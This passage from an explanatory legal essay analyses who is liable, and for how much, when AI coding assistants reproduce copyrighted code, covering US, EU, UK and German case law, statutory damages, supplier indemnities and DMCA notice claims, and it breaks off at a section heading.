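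After a thorough rewrite, Altai's replacement program had virtually no lines in common with the original. The two programs requested similar services from the operating system, but the operating system and the programs they had to work with dictated those services. Their organizational charts were also similar, but the trial judge gave this no weight because the charts were simple and obvious. The appeals judges admitted that the exact limits of protection for structure were "not completely clear". Having no text in common with the original therefore gives a developer a strong defense against an infringement claim, but not a guarantee, especially if the model has reproduced the architecture of a large module.

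### Where protection of behaviour ends

In the European Union, copyright does not protect a program's behaviour. *SAS Institute Inc. v World Programming Ltd* (2012), decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, concerned a statistical package whose customers wrote scripts in SAS Institute's own language. World Programming built a rival that ran the same scripts and, with a few minor exceptions, aimed to give the same outputs for the same inputs. The court held that functionality, programming languages and data file formats are not forms of expression of a program. SCL's legal commentary, *SAS Institute Inc v World Programming Ltd*, calls them the overarching ideas behind the program. Interfaces can still be protected, but only as far as they represent the author's creative choices, according to Gervais and Derclaye's reading of the decision in *The scope of computer program protection after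 SAS* (2012).

On this reasoning, much functional memorization would not infringe. The model that reproduced the commission rates for Plovdiv, Varna and Sofia copied a function's behavior but used different code. US law leads to a similar result because it excludes methods of operation from copyright.

World Programming, however, had only studied how the SAS software behaved. The High Court of England and Wales noted that nobody had suggested it had seen the source code or copied its text or structural design. Courthouse News reported that the EU judges distinguished this from obtaining the code and using it to write something similar, which could infringe. A code model has usually been trained on the source code itself. Copyright still doesn't protect the program's behaviour, but the original author can argue that the model's output also copies some of the source code's text or structure.

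### What Google v. Oracle decided

Copying protected code is lawful in the United States if the use is fair. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market.

The leading decision on code is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2021). Google wanted Java programmers to write apps for its Android phones. It wrote its own implementing code, which carries out each task, but copied about 11,500 lines of Java's declaring code, which gives each task a name and a place in the library. The declaring code connects a command such as `java.lang.Math.max(4, 6)` to the implementing code that returns the larger number.

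The trial judge ruled that the declaring code was a method of operation and outside copyright. An appeals court disagreed, because Google could have written its own declaring code. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed "purely for argument's sake" that copyright covered the code, and held by six votes to two that Google's use was fair. Justice Breyer reasoned that declaring code is further from the core of copyright than most programs, and that Google had copied it to let programmers use their existing skills on a new kind of device. Google copied only 0.4% of the 2.86 million lines in the Java library. The jury could also have found that Android did not harm the market for Java.

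The Court left open whether copyright protects declaring code. Haviv and colleagues are therefore wrong to cite the case as holding that widely used Java declarations were not protected. In dissent, Justice Thomas argued that such code is protected, though he found it hard to imagine when that protection would still matter after the majority's ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Google v. Oracle* (2021), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that the holding is formally narrow. The Court also declined to decide whether good faith matters to fair use, so someone who copies unknowingly cannot count on that innocence to support a fair use defense.

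The decision in Google v. Oracle would do little to help the developer with the retry function. Google copied the names that programmers had already learned and wrote the working code itself. An assistant that reproduces a library function copies the working code, which the developer then uses for the same purpose as the original, and nobody needs those exact lines for compatibility.

### Why no character count marks the boundary

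Lines 7 to 16 of the retry function are identical in both versions and contain 209 characters, not counting spaces. That would trigger a 150-character output filter, yet the only free choice in those lines is the word "silence". The joke on line 4 has a better claim to protection, but at 48 characters it falls below the filter's threshold.

The thresholds in the memorization studies, such as six matching lines or a BLEU score of 0.75, give the same weight to code that the task dictates as to code that the programmer chose freely. Xu and colleagues came closer to the legal question by requiring an identical comment, but they used the comment only as evidence that the model had copied the code.

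Haviv and colleagues propose that evaluators check whether an output resembles protected expression, whether the resemblance persists across different prompts, and whether similar output would arise without access to the original. A reference model can help with the last check. They also suggest using generative models to estimate how generic a passage is. This could work for loops and imports, but code that hundreds of projects have copied from one library would also look generic.

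A comparison of two snippets also leaves out the size of the original work. The U.S. Supreme Court illustrated this point about fair use with the sentence "When he awoke, the dinosaur was still there." Copying that sentence from a novel may be insubstantial, but it is also the whole of a short story by Augusto Monterroso. Similarly, if the retry function is one of 3,000 in its library, copying it takes a tiny part of the work. If the author published it as its own package, as programmers sometimes do, copying it takes nearly everything. The similarity score is the same in both cases.

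## What an unknowing copier has to pay

If a court finds that the copied lines were protected, it then decides what the copier owes. The copier's ignorance can reduce only one kind of award, and only under certain conditions.

Under Title 17 of the U.S. Code (2024), the copyright owner can choose between two kinds of award at any time before final judgment. The first is the owner's actual damages plus the infringer's profits from the copying. The second is statutory damages, which the court sets within fixed limits without requiring proof of loss. The court can also order the copier to stop.

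### Losses and profits

An author who gives a library away has few lost sales to claim, unless he also sells licences to companies that don't want to follow the GPL. A French telecom company had to pay over €900,000 for GPL violations in 2024, according to TianPan.co's *The AI Output Copyright Trap* (2026). The library's owner also sold commercial licences, so it could use their price to argue for damages. The telecom company, Orange, knew it was using the library, so the award is weak evidence of what an unknowing copier would pay.

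Profits are easier to claim because the owner has to prove only the infringer's gross revenue. The infringer must then prove its expenses and the share of profit that came from something other than the copied work. The statute makes no exception to this rule for innocent copying, so a company that can't separate the value of a copied module from the rest of its product could pay more than the module was worth.

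### From $200 to $150,000

Statutory damages are normally between $750 and $30,000 for each work. If the owner proves that the infringement was wilful, the court may award up to $150,000. If the infringer proves that it was not aware of infringing and "had no reason to believe" that it was, the court may, but doesn't have to, go as low as $200. State of mind also matters within the ordinary range, according to a Second Circuit decision quoted in Revision Legal's *Statutory Damages Under Copyright Law*.

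The award is per work, however many copies the infringer makes. A company that ships one copied function to a million customers owes one award. If it has copied from 30 separately published libraries, it owes 30 awards, which total at least $22,500 without the reduction. Thirty functions from the same library would normally be one work, because all the parts of a compilation together count as one work.

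In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions, Inc.* (Wood, 2010), the court that decided *Altai* applied these rules to two albums, *Songs for Dogs* and *Songs for Cats*. The case shows how small the sums can be. The songwriters had allowed Media Right to market the albums but not to copy them. Media Right passed them to a wholesaler, Orchard, and promised that selling them would not infringe anyone's copyright. Orchard later sold downloads, and its total revenue from the albums over six years was about $591.

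Orchard had to pay $200 per album because it had reasonably relied on the promise. Media Right had to pay $1,000 per album because it could not prove that it was innocent and the songwriters could not prove that it was wilful. The songwriters received $2,400 in all and had to pay their own lawyers.

A developer would have to make the same showing as Orchard. The library's author would point to GitHub's 1% estimate as a warning, and might add that the developer had turned off an available filter. The developer would reply that a general warning gives no reason to suspect one suggestion out of a hundred. That seems the better argument if the suggestion is an ordinary-looking function, but it is much weaker if the suggestion is 300 lines long and its error messages contain someone else's jokes.

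### When the original carried a notice

Even a developer who had no reason to suspect anything may lose the reduction because of the notice rule. Under section 401(d), reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Notice, Deposit, and Registration*, a court must give no weight to a plea of innocence if a proper notice appears on the published copies "to which a defendant in a copyright infringement suit had access". A proper notice includes the word "Copyright", its abbreviation or the © symbol; the year of first publication; and the owner's name.

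Some repositories fail this test without their owners noticing. The copyright notice at the top of the standard GPL text names the Free Software Foundation, which owns the text of the licence. A project that includes this file but no notice of its own gives readers the licence terms without identifying who owns the code.

It is harder to say what a copier owes when the repository had a proper notice but the assistant's output did not. The closest decisions concern music, which has an almost identical rule in section 402(d). Cecilia Gonzalez downloaded songs without copyright notices through the file-sharing network KaZaA. In *BMG Music v. Gonzalez*, Easterbrook (2005) held that the missing notices made no difference, because she had access to CDs that carried them and "readily could have learned, had she inquired" that the music was under copyright. She owed $750 for each of 30 songs.

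Another appeals court took the same approach with Whitney Harper, who was 16 when she downloaded 37 recordings and said she had thought it was like listening to internet radio. The trial judge had awarded $200 per recording. Clement (2010), in *Maverick Recording Co. v. Harper*, raised this to $750, or $27,750 in total, and held that Harper's understanding of copyright was irrelevant. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal, and Alito (2010), in *Harper v. Maverick Recording Co.*, dissented. He saw a strong argument that the rule covers only people who copy from a physical object with a notice on it, because only they can be presumed to have seen the warning.

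Read literally, the two appeals decisions would defeat most developers' claims of innocence. A public repository is open to anyone, so a court could say that every developer had access to its notice. But Gonzalez knew which songs she was taking and could have looked at the CDs. Developers who receive an unmarked function don't know that an original exists, let alone which of millions of repositories to open. Applying the rule to them would punish them for not making an inquiry they had no way to begin.

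*Bryant* doesn't settle whether the defence is available to the developer. The outcome seems to favour the developer, because Orchard had been given albums with notices on them and still paid only $200. But according to the Digital Media Law Project, the appeals court did not directly address whether the defence was available. No court appears to have decided how the notice rule applies to code from an AI model.

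The reduction lowers the minimum by $550 for one library, so it matters more when a product contains protected code from many. With 40 libraries, the minimum is $8,000 if the reduction applies to all of them and $30,000 if it applies to none.

### Why registration matters

Copyright exists without registration, but the owner of an unregistered work has much weaker remedies. Under section 412, a court cannot award statutory damages or attorney's fees for infringement that began after publication but before registration, unless the owner registered within three months of publication.

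Suppose an author publishes a library in March 2025, a company ships a copy of part of it in October, and the author finds out and registers in January 2026. The author can then sue, but cannot recover statutory damages from the company because its infringement began before the registration. A different company that first copies the library in February 2026 could have to pay statutory damages. An author outside the United States can generally sue in US courts without registering, but section 412 still limits what that author can recover.

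An owner who registers a copyright in time can recover far more than one who registers too late. Samuelson and Wheatland describe a case in which a judge proposed $25,000 for each of about 4,700 CDs that a company had copied into a database. The total could have exceeded $118 million, though there was no evidence that the owners were harmed or that the company profited. Owners who had registered too late would have had to prove their losses or the company's profits.

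Registration takes money and effort, and many open-source authors never expect to sue anyone, so claims over their code are often limited to actual damages, profits or an injunction. Losing the chance to recover attorney's fees may hurt these authors more than losing statutory damages. Courts have discretion to award fees to whichever side wins, and without that possibility few authors could afford a lawsuit over a few hundred dollars.

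### One copied module, three lawsuits

The 300-line networking module from the previous section has enough free choices to be protected by copyright. Suppose a company unknowingly ships it in a closed-source product of 60,000 lines, earning $400,000 in revenue and $100,000 in profit. The author, an American, offers the library only under the GPL and sells no other licence. The company stops shipping the code as soon as he writes to it.

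| | Registered in time, with notice | Registered in time, no notice | Not registered until after the copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory damages | $750 to $30,000; perhaps $200 if the notice rule doesn't apply | $750 to $30,000; $200 if the company proves innocence and the court agrees | None |
| Actual damages and profits | Little or no loss; a share of profits | The same | The same |
| Attorney's fees | Possible | Possible | None |
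| Injunction | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The share of profits is the hardest amount to predict. The module is 0.5% of the product's lines, and 0.5% of the profit is $500. But the company has to prove that the rest of the profit came from elsewhere, and a court doesn't have to divide the profit by line count. If the product depends on its networking, the share could be far higher. An author who registered in time could choose statutory damages instead if they were likely to be larger, but one who registered late could not.

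The company's conduct after the letter matters more than any entry in the table. If it keeps shipping the module once it knows about the copying, the infringement could become wilful, which raises the maximum for a registered work to $150,000. Under the test in *Bryant*, infringement is wilful if the defendant knew its conduct infringed or recklessly disregarded that possibility.

### Injunctions and the cost of replacement

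Section 502 of the Copyright Act lets a court issue an injunction on reasonable terms to prevent or restrain infringement, even if the infringer was not at fault. Stopping voluntarily does not always prevent one. Gonzalez argued that she had learned her lesson and given up her broadband connection, but Easterbrook upheld the injunction. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a Supreme Court decision about patents, courts have generally weighed the hardship to each side before issuing an injunction, which may help a company whose product contains a small copied part.

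For a software company, replacing the code can easily cost more than the damages. The cost depends on how much of the product relies on the copied code and on where the code runs. On a web service, the company can rewrite the module, test it and update its own servers. If the code is in cars or medical devices, the company must get the new version to every customer and may have to repeat safety checks. A court can also order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies. According to the congressional report on the Act, this wording was meant to let judges avoid needless waste.

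Finding the copied code is part of the expense. Companies often check for open-source code by listing a program's declared packages, but this misses pasted functions. Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *Ensuring Open Source Integrity*, mapped copying between open-source projects and found that declared dependencies revealed only 2.43% of it. They also judged 39.4% of the project combinations to be at potential risk of breaching a licence. A company that traces its module to a project under the MIT licence should therefore check whether that project copied it from somewhere else.

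### Whether a court can force the source code open

Under copyright law, a court can make a company pay and stop distributing, but it can't order the company to publish its whole product, which is the fear behind the "copyleft surprise." The company decides whether to publish its source code.

Companies more often release source code as part of a settlement. Developers of BusyBox, a GPL-licensed set of system tools, sued several companies that had put it in their products. Jahanshahi and colleagues note that these companies often agreed to release the source code.

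A California lawsuit may give courts another route, through contract law. In 2021, the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends open-source licences, sued the television maker Vizio. It argues that the GPL is a contract between Vizio and the software's developers, and that anyone who buys a Vizio television can enforce it. It asked for no money, only "specific performance", a court order to do what the contract requires, in this case handing over the source code.

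In December 2025 the judge indicated that she was inclined to order Vizio to hand over the code for one television model, according to heise online's *TV Software*. She sided with Vizio in a separate ruling that month. Today's General Counsel's *What the Vizio Ruling Means for Open Source and General Public License Compliance* explains that version 2 of the GPL does not require companies to ensure that modified code can be reinstalled on the device, or that the device still works fully afterwards. The law firm Baker Botts gave August 2026 as the trial date.

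Even if the Conservancy won completely, the ruling would not clearly apply to an unknowing copier. Vizio chose the software and could read its terms. Version 2 of the GPL treats modifying or distributing the program as acceptance of the licence, but someone who doesn't know he is distributing the program can hardly have agreed to it. The owner would still have a copyright claim against him, with copyright's remedies.

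### The United Kingdom and Germany

British and German law have no equivalent of the $750 minimum. They also have no registration requirement, so an author who never registered is in a better position there than in the United States. Both countries also give more weight to innocence in setting damages.

Section 97(1) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act denies damages against a defendant who did not know, and had no reason to believe, that copyright existed in the work. Believing that a licence covered the copying is not enough, because the test concerns whether copyright existed. A developer could say that he did not know of the work. The author could answer that everyone knows recent code is normally under copyright, and that the developer merely failed to ask whose it was. The wording fits someone who copies an old book thinking its copyright has expired much better than it fits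 someone who doesn't know he is copying. Even if the defence succeeds, the author can still obtain an injunction and claim the infringer's profits.

Under section 97 of the German Copyright Act (UrhG), the author can demand that the infringement stop, regardless of fault, and can seek an injunction where there is a risk of repetition. Damages require intent or negligence. The court may base them on the infringer's profits or on a reasonable licence fee, which is hard to set for a library that everyone can use for free. German courts expect businesses to take considerable care over the rights in what they publish, so a company that released generated code without checking it would probably struggle to show it was not negligent.

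Under section 100 of the same act, an infringer who acted neither deliberately nor negligently may pay compensation instead of removing the code, if removal would cause disproportionate harm and the author can reasonably be expected to accept money. For a company with a few copied lines in thousands of installed devices, this option could be worth more than any reduction in damages.

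## Whether the developer or the supplier made the copy

A company that unknowingly ships copied code usually got it from a coding assistant, whose supplier chose the training data, trained the model and ran the servers that generated the code. The original author may therefore want to sue the supplier instead of the developer, or sue both. Whether a claim against the supplier succeeds depends on which copy the lawsuit is about.

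### One function, three possible copies

Suppose again that an assistant returns the 20-line retry function from the GPL library. Copies of the function may then exist in three places.

| Where the copy is | Who acts | What a court has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights (another name for its parameters) | The supplier, during training | Whether numbers that can reproduce a work are a copy of it |
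| The output on the developer's screen | The supplier's servers, at the developer's request | Whose act caused the copy |
| The developer's project | The developer, who saves the file, and the company, which ships it | Only the usual questions about protection and copying |

Liability for the copy in the project is strict, so proving that the supplier infringed too does not excuse the developer. The law on weights and output still matters to him because it determines whether the author can sue anyone else, and whether a developer who downloads a model and runs it himself has another copy on his machine.

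### Who caused the output

Under strict liability, a defendant can infringe unknowingly but must still have done the copying. US courts call this requirement volitional conduct. It comes from *Netcom* (1995), in which a user posted copyrighted texts online and an internet provider's computers copied them automatically. The judge held that direct liability needs "some element of volition or causation", which is missing when a third party merely uses the defendant's system to make a copy. Someone who photocopies a page that he wrongly believes to be free of copyright has acted with volition, because the requirement doesn't include an intention to infringe.

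The copyright law blog post *Pressing the Reset Button on Volitional Conduct* (Copyhype, 2026) describes how appeals courts extended the idea. In *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004), it protected a property website whose staff had screened the photographs that users uploaded. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), it protected a cable company whose subscribers recorded television programmes on the company's own equipment. The judges in the cable case asked who "actually presses the button" and found that it was the subscriber.

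AI companies now rely on this reasoning. In February 2026, Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, asked a federal court to dismiss claims by two newspapers, arguing that users' queries had caused any infringing answers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026). The law firm Spencer West notes in *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield* that courts had not previously considered this argument for an AI search engine.

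Quizlet, a study website, uses AI models from OpenAI and Google. A publisher of nursing exam materials complained that Quizlet's AI tools were reproducing its content. In July 2026 a California federal court treated the AI as the user's tool and the user as the one who caused the copying, according to Thompson Coburn's *Education Platform Liability in the AI Era* (2026).

The library's author could distinguish *Quizlet* fairly easily. Students had uploaded the nursing materials themselves, and Quizlet trains no models. The developer in the retry example typed only a request, and the function came out of a model that the supplier had trained on files it chose. In his dissent in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), a Supreme Court case about streaming television, Justice Scalia reasoned that a copy shop that lets customers use its machines is not a direct infringer, but a video-on-demand service is, because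 it chooses the content. A supplier that gathers millions of repositories doesn't pick out individual functions the way a video service picks films, but it still seems closer to the video service than to the copy shop.

The button test, which attributes a copy to whoever pressed the button, works badly for coding assistants. Many offer a suggestion whenever the developer stops typing, so he may not have asked for anything. A coding agent can write and save thirty files after one instruction. Copyhype objects that the test assumes a single cause and ignores everyone who designed and ran the system. It would have courts ask which actor or actors were a sufficiently direct cause of the copying. *A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Goranin 2025) also treats volition as a question of causation, but defends the doctrine and considers how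 a supplier's precautions might count. If they do, a supplier that blocks matching code by default would be in a better position than one that doesn't.

### What Cox v. Sony changed

If a court decides that the developer alone caused the output, the author can still try to hold the supplier liable for the developer's infringement. Lawyers call this secondary liability, and it has two forms. Contributory infringement means encouraging or helping someone else to infringe. Vicarious liability applies to a party that profits directly from an infringement and could have stopped it.

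The Supreme Court narrowed contributory infringement sharply on 25 March 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. The Court threw out the verdict. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), it held that contributory infringement requires intent, and that an owner can prove intent in only two ways:

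- The defendant induced the infringement, for example by marketing its product for that purpose, as the file-sharing company Grokster did.
- The defendant provided a service tailored to infringement. A service with substantial lawful uses, like the video recorder in an earlier *Sony* case, does not qualify.

A supplier is not liable merely because it knows that some customers will infringe. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought the majority had limited secondary liability without any meaningful explanation. She would have left room for other theories, such as aiding and abetting.

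GitHub's estimate that about 1% of Copilot's suggestions match public code would therefore not make GitHub contributorily liable. The estimate shows knowledge, but Copilot plainly has lawful uses, so an author whose code was copied would need evidence that GitHub had promoted copying. Anderson argued in a New York University law journal in 2025 that the video-recorder rule might protect a model's developer only if it had no continuing relationship with users. That would have left most suppliers of hosted assistants exposed to liability. After *Cox*, such a relationship matters much less, since Cox had one with every subscriber it was accused of helping.

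Plaintiffs in AI cases have drawn the same conclusion. *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reports that the New York Times and other news publishers gave up their claim that OpenAI had "materially contributed" to its users' infringement. The judge dismissed that claim permanently in August 2026 and refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new contributory theories against Microsoft. A claim of active encouragement can survive. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that Disney and other studios, in their case against the image generator Midjourney, argue that *Cox* does not affect claims of intentionally promoting infringement.

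*Cox* left vicarious liability unchanged, but the author would struggle to show that the supplier profited directly. A lower court had cleared Cox on this point because Cox charged a flat fee whatever its customers did online. The *Quizlet* judge reasoned similarly, since paying users could use the AI tools more often but got no extra access to any particular material. An assistant's supplier earns the same for a copied function as for an original one, even if it charges by the token. The supplier could stop many copies by filtering the assistant's output, but the author has to prove both control and profit.

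The author's better claims against a supplier are now direct ones, over the output or the weights.

### Whether the weights contain a copy

US copyright law defines a copy as a material object that fixes a work so that people can perceive or reproduce it, with or without a machine. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files Are in the Computer* that a model can fit this definition. They say that a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. On their account, memorization happens in training, and an output that reproduces the text is only a symptom of it. They take no position on whether such a copy infringes.

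Cooper and Grimmelmann were answering OpenAI's defence that the New York Times had manipulated ChatGPT into reproducing its articles. The economist Tyler Cowen had mocked the newspaper by saying that a toothpick also "contains" any article, if you measure it finely enough and translate the length into English. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a model differs from a toothpick because training has made it better at producing some texts than others.

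The toothpick is a poor comparison because the person measuring it supplies everything, while a model can supply most of a passage itself. If a model produces a passage with probability p, the user has to supply roughly −log₂ p yes-or-no choices to get it. Suppose a model has never seen a 50-token passage and gives each token a probability of 10%. The user would have to make about 166 choices, so much of the passage comes from him. If the model returns the passage half the time, he has to make only one. A passage may also need few choices because it is predictable, so a court would still want a comparison with a reference model.

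Haviv and colleagues accept that models hold information about their training data but deny that this makes them copies. In their view, courts have cared about whether people can retrieve a work. An MP3 file counts as a copy because ordinary software plays it back. An encrypted PDF arguably does not if nobody has the key, although it holds the same information as the unencrypted file. They argue that extraction experiments are unlike a PDF reader because the experimenters supply part of the text and know what they are looking for. Researchers have also reconstructed pictures from brain scans, and nobody concludes that the brain contains a copy of the picture.

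This argument is strong for weakly memorized passages, because a passage that a model would produce once in 10²⁷ attempts is much like the encrypted file. It is weak for passages that the model produces in response to an ordinary request, because the assistant then works like a player. The two papers disagree most about passages in between, such as those that appear only when the tester types the preceding 50 tokens.

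Measurements can help a court place a particular work on this scale. Cooper and colleagues, including the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, tested open-weight models on books in 2025. Given a passage from the first Harry Potter novel, Llama 3.1 70B could produce the next 50 tokens correctly at least half the time for 42% of the book. The researchers could get it to generate nearly the whole book from the opening line alone. But most models had memorized little of most books. A court can therefore learn almost nothing from an average rate about whether a model contains one plaintiff's work, and authors whose works were memorized to very different degrees would find it hard to sue together. Likewise, the programmer who wrote the retry function can't tell from the low average rates that Meeus and colleagues measured whether a model has memorized his code.

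Even if the weights contain a copy, making it may be fair use in the United States. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge held that copying books to train Claude was fair use, though the plaintiffs did not claim that Claude's output infringed their copyrights. If a court decides that the copies in a model's weights infringe, anyone who downloads an open-weight model will be exposed to infringement claims too, because downloading reproduces the weights.

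### Munich and London

Two European courts considered models' weights within a week of each other in November 2025. On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. The case concerned the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT returned in response to simple requests. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court found the lyrics were reproduced both in the model and in its output. According to the law firm CMS, the lyrics counted as reproduced in the model even though they were present only as probability values spread across many parameters, because the model could still produce them recognizably.

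OpenAI relied on an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text. The judges accepted that the exception generally covers training. They held that it did not cover storing the lyrics, because data mining extracts information such as grammar and the relationships between words, according to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court*. Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* reports that they also refused to hold the user responsible for the output, since a simple prompt does not transfer liability. On this reasoning, the supplier of a coding assistant would be liable in Germany if the assistant returned a protected function in response to a developer's ordinary request. The developer would still be liable for the copy in his project.

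In London, Getty Images lost most of its case against Stability AI on 4 November 2025. Stability AI supplies Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on millions of Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about output after Stability AI blocked the prompts in question. That left secondary infringement, which requires an "infringing copy". Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that something intangible, such as a downloadable model, could be an infringing copy, but she found that Stable Diffusion was not one because its weights had never stored Getty's pictures. In December she allowed Getty to appeal on this point.

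The two courts took different views of what learning from a work leaves behind, but they also had different evidence and legal questions before them. GEMA had evidence that the model reproduced lyrics almost word for word. Getty accepted that the weights did not store its pictures, and argued that a model could be an infringing copy because of how Stability AI had made it. Haviv and colleagues point out that the examples with Getty's watermark came from prompts that copied the structure of Getty's own captions. A British judge who saw an assistant reproduce a 300-line module from a short request would have evidence that Smith did not.

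OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the Swiss firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending there. On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA against Suno, which generates music. Conventus Law reports that the court again treated memorization in the model as reproduction, and this time also prohibited offering the model to the public. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly. The Freelance, published by a branch of the British journalists' union, says in *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) that this "directly contradicted" the London ruling. The Munich court also applied US law to Suno's training in the United States and rejected fair use, although its view does not bind US judges.

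The EU's highest court may settle who is liable for a model's output. In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian court asked it whether a chatbot's provider infringes when a user's instruction matches or refers to a press article and the chatbot's response displays part of that article. The case was pending when the Munich court ruled on OpenAI, and the Munich judges chose not to send questions of their own.

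### Who pays under the contract

A supplier and its customer can agree on who pays for infringement, though their contract can't change who infringed. In September 2023 Microsoft announced a Copilot Copyright Commitment to reassure customers worried about infringement claims. *Responsible AI Starts with Licensing* (Kaufman, 2025) quotes the announcement. The commitment is an indemnity, a promise to defend the customer and pay any resulting judgment or settlement. Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises. The table summarizes the main terms the companies published between 2023 and 2025. Suppliers revise these terms often, and a customer can rely only on the version in its own contract.

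| Supplier | Who is covered | What can cost the customer its cover |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and GitHub | Business customers of paid Copilot products | Leaving off the required safeguards, such as GitHub's filter for matching code; trying to get infringing output |
| Google | Paying customers of listed cloud services | Deliberately creating or using output to infringe |
| Amazon | Customers of listed AWS services, including the paid version of its coding assistant | Disabling filters; customizing the model; using output that the customer should know may infringe |
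| OpenAI | Enterprise and API customers | Disabling or ignoring filters or citations; using output that the customer should know may infringe; altering the output |
| Anthropic | Customers on its commercial terms | Altering the output or combining it with other material; using output that the customer should know infringes |

These promises do little for students, hobbyists and others on free or personal plans. Developers who download an open-weight model and run it themselves get no such promise unless they buy the model from a company that offers one.

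The exclusions for altered or combined output fit software poorly, because developers nearly always edit a suggestion and always combine it with other code. The exclusions should matter only when the change or combination causes the claim. Copied lines infringe regardless of the code around them, so a customer should usually be able to overcome these exclusions. But the customer would have to show which lines came from the assistant, and few developers keep records of the suggestions they accept.

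An indemnity also doesn't give the company permission to use the copied code. If an author objects to the retry function, the company still has to remove it or comply with the GPL, and the supplier may not pay for the rewriting or the delay. The author can sue the company whatever its contract with the supplier says, because he did not sign it. The indemnity helps most when the supplier is large and the claim is for damages, and least when the copied code is in a device that the company can't easily update.

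### Treating the AI system as the infringer

Goodyear's proposal to treat the AI system itself as the infringer also covers suppliers. Under his "notice-and-revision" test, a supplier that learned of a specific infringing output would have to prevent similar ones.

*Cox* has undercut this half of the proposal. Goodyear based the test on knowing about an infringement and "materially" contributing to it, and the Supreme Court has since ruled that this is not enough. If courts adopted his legal fiction today, the system would be the infringer, and the supplier and developer would be liable only if they had encouraged copying. Otherwise, the copyright owner would have a valid claim only against the system, which has no money.

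Two professors replied in the same magazine, Issues in Science and Technology, under the title *AI and Copyright Law*. One, who teaches management at New York University, would keep responsibility with users, who can check for plagiarism before they publish. Checking code is harder than the professor suggests, because a developer can search for an exact passage but may not find one with renamed variables.

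The other, a law professor at the University of Texas, calls the fiction a "conceptual scarecrow" and prefers to ask openly what suppliers should have to do. He argues that making them liable for every infringing output would lead them to block too many lawful ones, while requiring them only to answer complaints would ignore their control over the design. He would make them liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions. This standard suits coding assistants well, because a supplier can compare its output with an index of public code far more easily than each of its customers can. But copyright law has no such negligence standard, and after *Cox* Congress would probably have to create one, because the Supreme Court has refused to extend secondary liability beyond the two forms it already recognized.

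## Missing licence notices and Doe v. GitHub

When a coding assistant reproduces a function without its author's name and licence, the author may have a claim under US law that is separate from copyright infringement. Section 1202(b) of the Copyright Act, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, forbids the removal of copyright management information (CMI), such as the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence terms. Copyright infringement is strict liability, but a Section 1202(b) claim depends on what the defendant knew. The programmers who sued over Copilot relied on Section 1202(b), and on 16 September 2026 they lost in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

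### What the defendant must have known

Section 1202(b) covers three acts: intentionally removing or altering CMI, distributing CMI that the defendant knows someone has altered without permission, and distributing copies of a work while knowing that someone has removed its CMI without permission. The author must therefore prove intent or knowledge about the notice, and also that the defendant knew, or in a civil case had reasonable grounds to know, that the act would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" infringement.

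A group of photographers failed to meet the second requirement in *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018). CoreLogic's software for estate agents automatically removed the data embedded in uploaded photographs, which could include the photographer's name. The Ninth Circuit ruled for CoreLogic because the photographers had shown only that the missing data might help someone infringe. They needed evidence, such as a past pattern of infringement, that CoreLogic had reason to expect this to happen.

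A developer who accepts the 20-line retry function from the GPL library therefore infringes copyright without violating section 1202(b). He never saw the library's header, so he did not intentionally remove it, and he does not know that anyone else did. His position is weaker if the library's author writes to him and he keeps shipping the function without the notice, because he then knows the notice is missing. The author would still have to show that someone removed it.

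The false "V. Petkov" notice that Copilot attached to the Quake function falls under a different rule, section 1202(a), which requires the defendant to know that the information is false and to intend to help or hide an infringement. An author could hardly prove either about a notice that a model made up in response to a user's prompt.

| | Copyright infringement | Section 1202(b) | Breach of the licence as a contract |
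|---|---|---|---|
| What the defendant did | Copied protected expression | Removed the CMI, or distributed CMI or copies knowing of the change | Broke a term it had agreed to |
| State of mind | Irrelevant to liability | Intent or knowledge about the CMI, and at least reason to expect infringement | Irrelevant to the breach, but the defendant must have accepted the terms |
| Must a US author register before suing? | Yes | Most courts do not require it | No |
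| Damages without proof of loss | Yes, per work, if the author registered in time | Yes, $2,500 to $25,000 per violation | Generally no |

### The complaint of November 2022

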